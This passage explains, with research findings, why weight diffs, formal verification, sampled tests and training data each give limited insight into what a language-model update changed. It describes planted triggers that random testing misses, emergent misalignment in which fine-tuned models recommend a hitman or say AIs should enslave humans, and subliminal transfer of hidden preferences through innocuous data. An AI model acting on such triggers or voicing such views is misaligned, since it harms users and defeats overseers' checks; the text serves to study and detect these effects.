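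For questions about a third topic, cookery, the units have the values (2, 2), so the careful edit raises the cookery score by 0.4. With only two weights, no edit can change the tax score without changing at least one of the other two. Language models have billions of weights, but they also have a very large number of things to represent. Chang and colleagues argue that, in models that represent so much, finding an update that changes one fact without interfering with unrelated ones is often too hard.

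*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarises earlier research by Liu and colleagues on neurons in real models that encode particular kinds of relation between things. Knowledge of each relation was spread over many neurons, different relations shared neurons, and switching off the neurons for one relation could affect others.

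The location of a change is also a poor guide because effects travel through the network. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and an update changes both, the new output is

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) = Wx + ΔW·x + W·Δx + ΔW·Δx

ΔW·x comes from the change to the layer's own weights, while W·Δx comes from the old weights acting on an input that earlier layers have altered. In the models that *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) examined before and after reinforcement learning, W·Δx accounted for most of the change in a typical layer's output. A layer can therefore behave quite differently even if its own weights have hardly changed.

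The number of changed weights can mislead too, since even ordinary LoRA changes whole matrices by training far fewer numbers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) takes this further with TinyLoRA, a method that trains only a handful of numbers, v₁, v₂ and so on, and spreads them over each matrix. The change to a matrix is

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the strongest directions of the old matrix, and P₁, P₂ and so on are fixed random matrices. Changing a single v can alter every entry of W. These updates often came close to the performance of full fine-tuning with less than one kilobyte of trained numbers, though only for reinforcement learning on large models.

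### Removing a single weight

A very small edit can also make a model useless. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can stop a model from producing sensible text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing. Apple's *The “Super Weight”* shows Llama-7B completing a sentence reasonably, then writing gibberish after one of its roughly seven billion weights is set to zero.

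Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold and accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing between four answers is evidently easier for a damaged model than writing text, so a reviewer who ran only the multiple-choice test would have underestimated the damage to OLMo-7B.

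In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the weights with the largest values and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But these models may have super weights elsewhere, so the test supports only the conclusion that a weight's size doesn't show whether it is critical. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between models when a whole channel, which carries one number from layer to layer, is removed. Removing the channel with the largest values made LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only slightly.

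Subramanian and colleagues also found that training the same number of weights could have opposite effects on accuracy. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy fell to 26.3%. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the layers that contain most of the largest weights, its accuracy rose to 64.2%.

The largest entries in a diff don't seem to be critical in the way that super weights are. The researchers trained a LoRA update, located the 1,000 positions where it had changed the weights most, and trained again with those positions frozen. Accuracy was 62.8% with the positions frozen and 62.7% without. Training can therefore reach about the same accuracy without changing those positions, but this doesn't show that someone could delete those entries from a finished update without harm. A forum post, *Superweight Surgery*, reports a similar result for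 repairing a damaged model. After a super weight was deleted from OLMo-1B, training a small patch to one row of a matrix recovered about 93% of the lost performance without restoring the original weight.

### Code models trained on loose and strict tests

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, contains the most detailed comparison of where weights changed and where behaviour changed. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to solve programming-competition problems, and rewarded a program only if it passed a set of tests. Simple, slow programs can pass tests with small inputs but run out of time or memory on large ones, so the researchers could loosen the reward by leaving out the tests with large inputs.

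They used six versions of the reward. The loosest included only tests with inputs of up to 100 characters, the next four raised the limit tenfold each time, and the strictest included every test. They trained a separate model with each reward, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same problems. Their main model had 32 billion weights and 64 layers. They repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-weight model and with versions of the larger model that could run Python or use a computer terminal.

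The researchers then evaluated all the models with the full tests on new problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming questions. They repeated three of the training runs with three random seeds each. After 6,000 steps, models trained on inputs of up to 1,000 characters exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts at hard problems, compared with 8.7% for models trained on every test. But the models trained on every test gave wrong answers or crashed in 49.0% of these attempts, compared with 37.5% for the others, because large inputs require cleverer algorithms, which are harder to get right. Over the whole benchmark, success rates were almost identical, at 61.7% for models trained on the shorter inputs and 61.6% for those trained on every test.

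A program that runs out of time may also contain an undetected bug. To check, Zheng and colleagues reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit and asked another language model to judge those that still failed. They reclassified between 5% and 32% of the slow programs as incorrect, depending on the setting and the reward, but the trade-off remained.

### An even change with an uneven effect

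The researchers then subtracted the weights of a loosely trained model from those of a strictly trained one. An even spread over the 64 layers would put 1.56% of the difference's squared size in each layer. Layers 2 to 63 were all close to that figure, with layers 24 to 36 slightly above it, and only layers 0 and 1 were clearly below. The change was also spread over many directions within each layer, where the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared size.

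To find out which layers mattered, Zheng and colleagues built hybrid models, taking some layers from the strict model and the rest from the loose one. The first 16 and last 16 layers made almost no difference to the number of programs that timed out. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced the whole shift or slightly more. Swapping just layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, produced about half of it.

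Nearly half of the squared change was therefore in layers with almost no influence on this behaviour. The first-order approximation suggests why. It estimates the total effect by multiplying each layer's gradient by its part of the diff and adding the results, so parts of equal size can contribute very different amounts. The outer layers might still affect something the researchers didn't measure, such as the style of the programs. A reviewer with only the table of layer sizes would have had no reason to pick out the middle layers, and the researchers could identify them only by running the hybrids.

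### Between two checkpoints and beyond them

Zheng and colleagues also mixed the two models weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_loose + α·θ_strict

The mixture is the loose model at α = 0 and the strict model at α = 1. As α rose from 0 to 1, gradually fewer programs ran out of time and more gave wrong answers, while the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat. The mixtures showed the same trade-off as the models the researchers had trained separately on intermediate rewards.

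The trend continued outside the two endpoints, where the formula extrapolates. Between α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, the solve rate stayed nearly flat while the balance of failures kept shifting. On 141 problems that both versions solved, correct programs at α = 2 ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's. At more extreme values, the model more often ran out of tokens before producing a valid program. The usable range was narrower for the 7-billion-weight model.

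The first-order approximation would predict roughly this smooth behaviour for small changes and a breakdown for large ones, as happened at the extremes. The smoothness also depended on the two models differing in only one aspect of their training. When the researchers mixed two models trained for different objectives, one to succeed on a single attempt and the other to succeed at least once in eight attempts, mixtures between them still varied smoothly, but extrapolating as far as α = −0.5 or 1.5 made the results worse.

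The solve rate stayed flat, but the set of problems the models solved changed a lot. Zheng and colleagues tested 123 hard problems at values of α from −2 to 3, with ten attempts at each problem. The models solved 24.4% of the problems at every value, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% (58 problems) at only some. The last figure covers the whole range of α, and neighbouring versions differed much less. Of the problems that at least one of two neighbours solved, both solved more than 80%. This overlap fell steadily as the versions got further apart, to about 55% between the two extremes. With ten attempts per problem, luck must explain some of the changes, but it wouldn't explain this steady fall.

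One of the hard problems asks where horizontal bars falling through a grid will come to rest. The model trained only on the smallest tests solved it in all five attempts, while the model trained on every test gave a wrong answer each time. In the attempt the researchers reproduce, the first model tried several shortcuts and then simulated the fall step by step.

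## Can it be proved that two versions of a model behave the same?

Zheng and colleagues tested their diff by running models on a set of programming problems, so their results cover only those problems. A proof would cover every input. Researchers can prove that some statements hold for every input to a small network, but they first have to decide what counts as the same behaviour.

### Exact, approximate and top-1 equivalence

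The strictest standard is exact equality, which requires both versions to give the same output for every input. Swapping the two hidden units in the four-weight network meets this standard. Few real updates could meet it, since developers normally update a model to change its behavior.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use two looser standards. Let f₁ be the old version, f₂ the new one, and X a set of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of one photograph. The versions are ε-equivalent on X if

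‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

where ‖·‖ can stand for the largest change in any single output. They are top-1 equivalent on X if the same output has the highest score in both versions for every x in X.

Neither of these standards implies the other. If a network's scores for "cat" and "dog" go from 2.00 and 1.99 to 1.99 and 2.00, each score has moved by only 0.01, but the answer has changed. If they go from 2 and 1 to 20 and 10, the answer is the same even though the scores have moved by 18 and 9.

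For a language model that always picks the highest-scoring token, top-1 equivalence on every possible text would guarantee identical replies. Most chatbots pick tokens with some randomness, so ε-equivalence is more relevant to them. If no logit moves by more than ε, the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or about 1.02 for ε = 0.01. But these factors multiply over a reply, so at that ε the probability of a particular 500-token reply could change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

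### Why equivalence is hard to decide

No general method can determine whether two arbitrary ordinary computer programs behave the same, so the problem is called undecidable. Suppose program A prints 0, while program B runs some other program P and then prints 0. A and B behave the same only if P finishes, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide this for every P.

A ReLU network with fixed weights is a much simpler kind of program. It has no loops, and each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the outputs are just sums of the inputs multiplied by constants, plus a constant, so a standard solver can quickly find the largest difference between the two versions' outputs. Equivalence is decidable because the verifier can repeat this for every on-off pattern. But two networks with 250 hidden units each have up to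 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns between them, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

Better methods skip most of the patterns, but probably none is fast in every case. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and the 2024 paper proves the same for top-1 equivalence. In a coNP problem, a "no" answer always has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here, the evidence is the on-off pattern at a point where the versions differ. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other coNP problem. These include many famous problems in logic and scheduling, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves all of them quickly.

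The 2021 proof starts from the problem of verifying a single network, which was already known to be hard. The verifier receives a network N and a list of linear conditions on its input and output, and has to decide whether any input meets them all. For example, it might check whether a collision-avoidance network ever advises a pilot to fly straight on when another aircraft is close ahead.

The proof turns this into a question about two networks. The first is N, and the second computes N(x) + d(x), where

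d(x) = max(0, 2ε − m(x))

and m(x) comes from extra ReLU units that measure how badly x breaks the conditions. If x meets every condition, m(x) is at most ε, so d(x) is at least ε. If x breaks any condition, m(x) is more than ε and d(x) is less than ε. The two networks therefore fail to be ε-equivalent exactly when some input meets all the conditions, and a fast equivalence checker would also solve the original problem quickly.

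The same construction works for two networks that differ in only one weight. The first network can contain all the extra units too, with the weight from d to the output set to 0 instead of 1. So even a diff with a single nonzero entry can be as hard to assess as any other.

These results concern the worst case, and many pairs of networks are easy to compare. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the worst case is harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that reads a text of any length and accepts or rejects it. The paper proves that deciding whether two of these accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the time needed for a problem this hard can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the transformers' description. One reason is that a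 small transformer can count extremely high, so it may differ from a transformer that rejects everything only on texts too long for anyone to write out.

The answer also depends on the arithmetic. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, examined the related problem of whether a transformer accepts at least one input. This is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, but the paper shows that it becomes decidable, though still very hard, in some settings where each number has a fixed number of bits.

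### Following the difference through both networks

The simplest way to compare two versions on a region is to find the range of each one's outputs and subtract. This usually gives a very loose result. Suppose an update to the four-weight network raises both output weights by 0.1:

f₁(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

f₂(x) = 2.1·ReLU(x) + 3.1·ReLU(−x)

A reviewer wants to prove that the outputs differ by less than 0.15 for every x between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit's value is between 0 and 1, so the old output, f₁, is between 0 and 5 and the new output, f₂, is between 0 and 5.2. Subtracting these ranges shows only that f₂ − f₁ is between −5 and 5.2, because the subtraction doesn't account for both versions receiving the same x.

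Differential verification, which Paulsen and colleagues introduced in 2020, passes the region through both networks together and keeps a separate bound on the difference between their values. This bound starts at 0 because the inputs are identical. At each layer, the verifier first bounds the combined effect of the layer's weight diff and the difference carried over from earlier layers. It then accounts for ReLU, which can't widen the gap between two numbers. Across the region, a unit may be always on, always off, or on for some inputs and off for others, so there are nine combinations for a unit and its counterpart in the other version. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues released with their 2024 paper, handles six of these exactly and uses a slightly wide bound for the other three.

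In the example, the input weights are unchanged, so the hidden units have the same values in both versions. At the output, the difference is 0.1 times the positive unit plus 0.1 times the negative unit, which the verifier bounds between 0 and 0.2. This is far tighter than before, but the upper bound is still above 0.15, so the verifier splits the region at 0. The negative unit is off when x is between 0 and 1, and the positive unit is off when x is between −1 and 0, so the difference is at most 0.1 in each half. This is below 0.15, which completes the proof.

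In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting the pieces where the bound is too loose, each time along the input that seems to affect the output bounds most. When a bound fails, it also runs both networks on a point that might be a counterexample, and stops if it is one. Often the verifier runs out of time without finding a proof or a counterexample.

Together with the other weights, the size of a weight diff can help bound how much the update could change the network's outputs. In the 2021 experiments, an earlier differential tool, ReluDiff, quickly verified aircraft networks whose weights had changed by about 0.00009 on average because they were stored with fewer bits. On retrained versions, whose weights had changed by about 0.48 on average, it was much slower and failed to prove the tighter bounds. *SimCert* (2026), which offers probabilistic certificates that a compressed network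 behaves like the original, also relies on small weight differences to get tighter bounds.

### What the tools have proved

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks before and after pruning, which removes units or weights to make a network smaller. Some of the pruned networks also had further training. The table gives the results for four sets of comparisons. Each comparison covers two networks, one region and one standard of equivalence.

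| Task | Hidden units per network | Standard | Comparisons | Proved equivalent | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 250 | ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 153 |
| Handwritten digits, pruned | 200 | ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 62 |
| Handwritten digits, pruned and retrained | up to 3,072 | ε = 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 310 |
| Particle collisions | up to 160 | top-1 where confident | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 |

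VeryDiff settled nearly all the aircraft comparisons, where the networks have only five inputs. The digit networks have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and for the retrained ones VeryDiff settled only about a quarter of the comparisons within its two-minute limit. Tracking the difference increased the number of comparisons it proved in the second row from 23 to 352, out of 701.

The regions for the digit networks were also small. Each contained variations of one image in which either every pixel could change slightly or 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value. A proof for one image doesn't apply to others, so even a complete set of proofs would have covered only these variations of 100 reference images.

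### Why confidence thresholds help

Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence and made VeryDiff slower. If the old version's two best answers are nearly tied, even a tiny difference in the scores could reverse their order, and a large region almost always contains near-ties. Pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so top-1 equivalence on a large region is usually false anyway.

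Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker standard, δ-top-1 equivalence. It requires the new version to give the same answer only where the old version's confidence, the probability it gives its top answer, is at least δ. This condition guarantees a gap between the old version's top score and every other score of at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

which is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. If the verifier can show that the update moves every score by less than 1.1, no other answer can overtake the top one.

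This standard allowed much larger regions, which in the particle experiments extended up to three standard deviations from the average input. It also produced the 1,427 counterexamples in the table. Each is an input on which the old version was confident and the new one gave a different answer, which is unsurprising because many of these pruned networks had lost a lot of accuracy. VeryDiff found a proof for 77 comparisons, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, found one for 18.

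A high threshold makes a proof easier to find but less useful. At δ = 0.9999999, one of the values tested, the guarantee covers only inputs on which the old version was almost certain. A proof of equivalence also doesn't show that the old version was right, so if it was confidently wrong on a covered input, the proof shows that the new version makes the same mistake.

### Progress since 2024, and the distance to a language model

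Much of the recent work on tracking differences compares two runs of one network on slightly different inputs, rather than two versions of a network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to this problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the splitting step by dividing the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen unit is positive or negative. The resulting tool solved more of 817 test problems than tools that split on each run's units separately. The test problems still came from aircraft advice, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. The technique might also help compare two versions of a network, but Fukuda and colleagues did not test this.

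Verifiers have also begun to handle attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest possible bound on one step of attention, given only the range of each score that enters it, and demonstrates it on attention models that classify small images.

Language models are much larger than the networks in the VeryDiff experiments. The largest of those networks has about 2.9 million weights, and Qwen3-8B, the model that Goel and colleagues taught to talk about basketball, is more than 2,700 times that size. Depth is also an obstacle, because the bounds get looser with each layer. VeryDiff gained less from tracking differences in networks with four hidden layers than in networks with two.

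Text also makes it hard to choose a useful region. Changing a pixel slightly gives another plausible image, but words can't be changed by small amounts, so verifiers vary the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) takes this approach and acknowledges that it may have limited practical value for language. Most points in such a region correspond to no text, and a paraphrase of the prompt may lie well outside it.

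Rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic are another problem, and they are considerable in bfloat16. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the available equivalence tools handled these errors rigorously.

Some tools check whether two implementations of the same large language model are equivalent. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), for example, compares implementations in different software frameworks. This can reveal a faulty conversion, but it doesn't tell a developer what new weights will do.

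Even if a verifier could handle a whole language model, the developer would still have to choose what to prove. An update that teaches the model this week's news should change some answers, so if the two versions were fully equivalent, the update would have failed. The developer would want to prove that everything else stayed the same, and would have to define "everything else" precisely enough for a solver to check.

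### What a sample can establish

Testers of language models therefore rely on samples of inputs. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so its possible inputs are finite, but there are too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, inputs of just ten tokens. At a billion inputs per second, running them all would take more than 10²⁰ times the age of the universe.

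A random sample can still limit how often two versions differ. Suppose a tester counts a prompt as a failure if the new version's reply is unacceptable and the old version's was fine. If a fraction p of prompts fail, the probability that n independent prompts all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly

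p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After 20 prompts without a failure, the number of prompts Goel and colleagues gave each model, the bound is about 14%. If some prompts fail, as in most ordinary test sets, the comparison requires a different statistical method.

A random sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If one prompt in a million triggers a behaviour, the same formula gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in about three million random prompts. One million prompts give a 63% chance, and 10,000 give only 1%. Yet a service that answers 100 million similar prompts a day would show the behaviour about 100 times. The calculation assumes that the tester would recognise the behaviour, which may be difficult if the change is subtle.

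The bound applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. A tester who samples last month's English conversations learns little about prompts in Welsh, or about how people will use the model after a new feature appears. The prompts must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 30 questions provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate questions. If the developer fixes the failures and runs the same prompts again, a result with no failures no longer supports the bound, because the developer has fitted the model to those prompts.

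People who want to trigger a behaviour choose their prompts deliberately, so random tests can miss it. A message that opens with "Your SEP code is 432123" might never occur in ordinary conversations, so a model could pass millions of tests drawn from them and still respond to the code every time. A tester who knew the wording and that the code had six digits could try all million codes, but without that knowledge she would have no reason to try any. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, no feasible amount of testing can find certain planted behaviours.

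## Does the training data reveal what an update changed?

A reviewer who can't read a weight diff can still try to read the training examples that produced it, since those are in ordinary language or code. Developers may also publish release notes that describe an update in a few sentences.

### What the data show, and who can see them

Training examples are good evidence of how a model will behave on similar prompts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers all contained a security flaw. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new requests of the same kind, as a reader of the training examples would expect.

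Most reviewers never see the training data, because the developers of leading models rarely publish it, though OLMo's do. Even a customer who supplies the examples for fine-tuning may not know how the developer trained on them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that OpenAI gives no details of the procedure its fine-tuning service uses.

Training data also takes a long time to read. At a minute per example, even a small dataset of 6,000 examples takes 100 hours. Reinforcement learning has no example answers to read, so a reviewer would need to study the prompts and whatever scores the model's answers. Release notes are quicker to read, but they describe what the developer meant to change or happened to notice.

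### Insecure code and a wish to rule the world

Betley and colleagues then asked their fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each question and used a second model to score every answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence. After excluding incoherent answers, they judged 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious, compared with none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included a recommendation of a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and a statement that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 showed little of the effect.

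They trained three kinds of control model to find out which feature of the data was responsible, and none showed similar behaviour:

- Models trained on secure answers to the same kind of request. Fine-tuning on code is therefore not enough to cause the effect.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests. These "jailbroken" models did what users asked but were not malicious on ordinary questions, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. A loss of refusals therefore doesn't explain the result.
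- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests in which the user asks for it, for example for educational purposes. The flawed code alone is therefore not enough either.

Betley and colleagues suggest that what matters is the intent the assistant appears to have in the examples. The third control also shows that a release note can be accurate without revealing what an update changed. "Trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code" would accurately describe both datasets, but only one of them produced a model that praised Nazi ideology.

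Another experiment used training data that reveals even less. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 number sequences. They then removed the instruction from the data and trained a new copy of GPT-4o on it. Some of the numbers, such as 666 and 911, have unpleasant associations, but the dataset contains no advice or opinions. The new model still gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data. Models trained on numbers from ordinary GPT-4o gave almost none.

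Format also affected the insecure-code models. All of them gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer inside a Python template, including some that had seemed unaffected. A tester who had seen the training data would know to try that template.

### Replications and disputes

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any one field made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, but correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming the training data could miss the problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong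 answers also caused misalignment.

A very small update can produce emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite later work that produced it with a single rank-one LoRA adapter, and in models with as few as half a billion weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that harmful examples in a prompt can have a similar effect with no weight update. The original model apparently contains most of what is needed for the misaligned behavior, and the training data only bring it out.

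There are several explanations of how they do so. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model has already had. That can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had never had such training. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to internal features that represent unpleasant characters.

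Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is predictable if one looks at the base model as well as the data. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and ran each through the base model, recording its activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a text). For each prompt they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(a, ā)

where a is the list of activations for that prompt and ā is the average for the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts that had been closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. They chose the best layer for each combination, which flatters the figure somewhat, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes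 Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad advice about blood donation into a Python function that returned the same advice. These changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A reviewer would not have predicted this reduction from a summary of the content.

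Training that removes misalignment may be as sensitive to the form of the data as training that causes it. Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in answer length between the two datasets. Once the lengths matched, training could move the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

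### Numbers that carry a preference for owls

In these experiments, a careful reader could find something wrong with the data, even if it was only the number 666. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that doesn't refer to it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate number sequences. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

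*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a simple experiment with a small image network. The network has one set of outputs for recognising handwritten digits and another, the "ghost" outputs, with no task. One copy of the network, the teacher, learns to recognise digits. A second copy, the student, starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on images of pure noise. The student's training data contains no digits or labels, yet it acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits.

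The explanation follows from the first-order approximation. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights and the teacher then changes by a small diff Δ. For an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about

c = ∇f(x) · Δ

Training the student to match the teacher moves its weights along the gradient, in proportion to the gap. With a learning rate of η, the first step is ηc∇f(x). Multiplying this step by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

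ηc∇f(x) · Δ = ηc²

A square can't be negative, so whatever x is about, the student moves partly towards the teacher unless c is zero. If Δ came from a small gradient step that made owls a more likely answer, the student's step will also make them more likely.

In the tax and cookery example, suppose a teacher has the diff (0.3, −0.1), which raised its tax score by 0.8 and its cookery score by 0.4. A student with the old weights trains only on the cookery question until its cookery score matches the teacher's. The gradient is the hidden units' values for cookery, (2, 2), so both weights rise by 0.1. The units' values for tax are (3, 1), so the student's tax score rises by 0.4, half the teacher's increase, although no training example mentioned tax.

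A different model trained on the same cookery data might have units with the values (2, 0) for cookery and (0, 3) for tax. Raising its cookery score by 0.4 changes only the first weight and leaves the tax score unchanged. The effect of a dataset therefore depends on the model trained on it, and nobody could tell from the data alone which of the two outcomes would occur.

The argument covers only the first step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will also go in the teacher's direction. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change if the teacher has moved far from the common starting point.

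### Does the student need the same starting weights?

Experiments with language models mostly support the theory, though less neatly than the algebra suggests. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. They counted how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. The first four rows of the table are for small Pythia models with 160 million weights.

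| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, original training texts in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

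The effect is therefore much stronger when the student is a copy of the teacher's original model, but it doesn't vanish otherwise. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the research as a whole. Researchers still disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found it with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning, whereas Tang and colleagues found it with both.

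Blank and colleagues also propose that a preference passes from teacher to student as a shift in activations. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant amount, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. By adding the shift directly to the original model, they could predict fairly well which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift didn't change the model's stated preferences, and the students didn't acquire the preference either.

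To look for the signal in the numbers themselves, Tang and colleagues kept only the frequency of each number in the teacher's output and drew new sequences at random from those frequencies. The new sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. A reviewer could easily count the numbers in a dataset, but could not tell from the counts alone that a slight excess of one number would make this particular model prefer elephants.

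The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that had learned to count the letters in words. A copy of the original model improved at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 general instructions. A different model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, did not improve when trained on the teacher's answers, though it reached 80.9% accuracy when trained directly on letter counting.

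### Are these cases typical?

Researchers built these datasets to produce surprising results, or found them while looking for such results. Most fine-tuning may well do roughly what the data suggest. The control models support this, since training on secure code, correct advice or numbers from an ordinary model produced little or no misalignment.

The broadest evidence comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and for 12 of these they also trained on the same prompts with good answers. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on topics outside the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

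(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model always misbehaves. For the four behaviours that they scored against a correct answer, the average was 0.26 after training on the bad data and −0.02 after training on the matching good data.

Bad data don't always have a large effect either. With Domingues and colleagues' training settings, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, averaged over the eight models, although the models became more discriminatory. Betley and colleagues report that in the OpenAI experiments, misalignment emerged only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. When Wang and colleagues trained models on human-written text instead of synthetic data, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

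This is decent evidence that good data rarely make a model malicious, but weaker evidence that they have no unexpected effects, because the tests measured only bad behaviour. They would have missed a new fondness for elephants or an error about Platonic solids. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and they can't rule out that the test questions were in some models' original training data. Data that look harmless can also cause emergent misalignment. One example is a dataset of unpopular tastes used by Li and colleagues, in which the assistant admits, for instance, to liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

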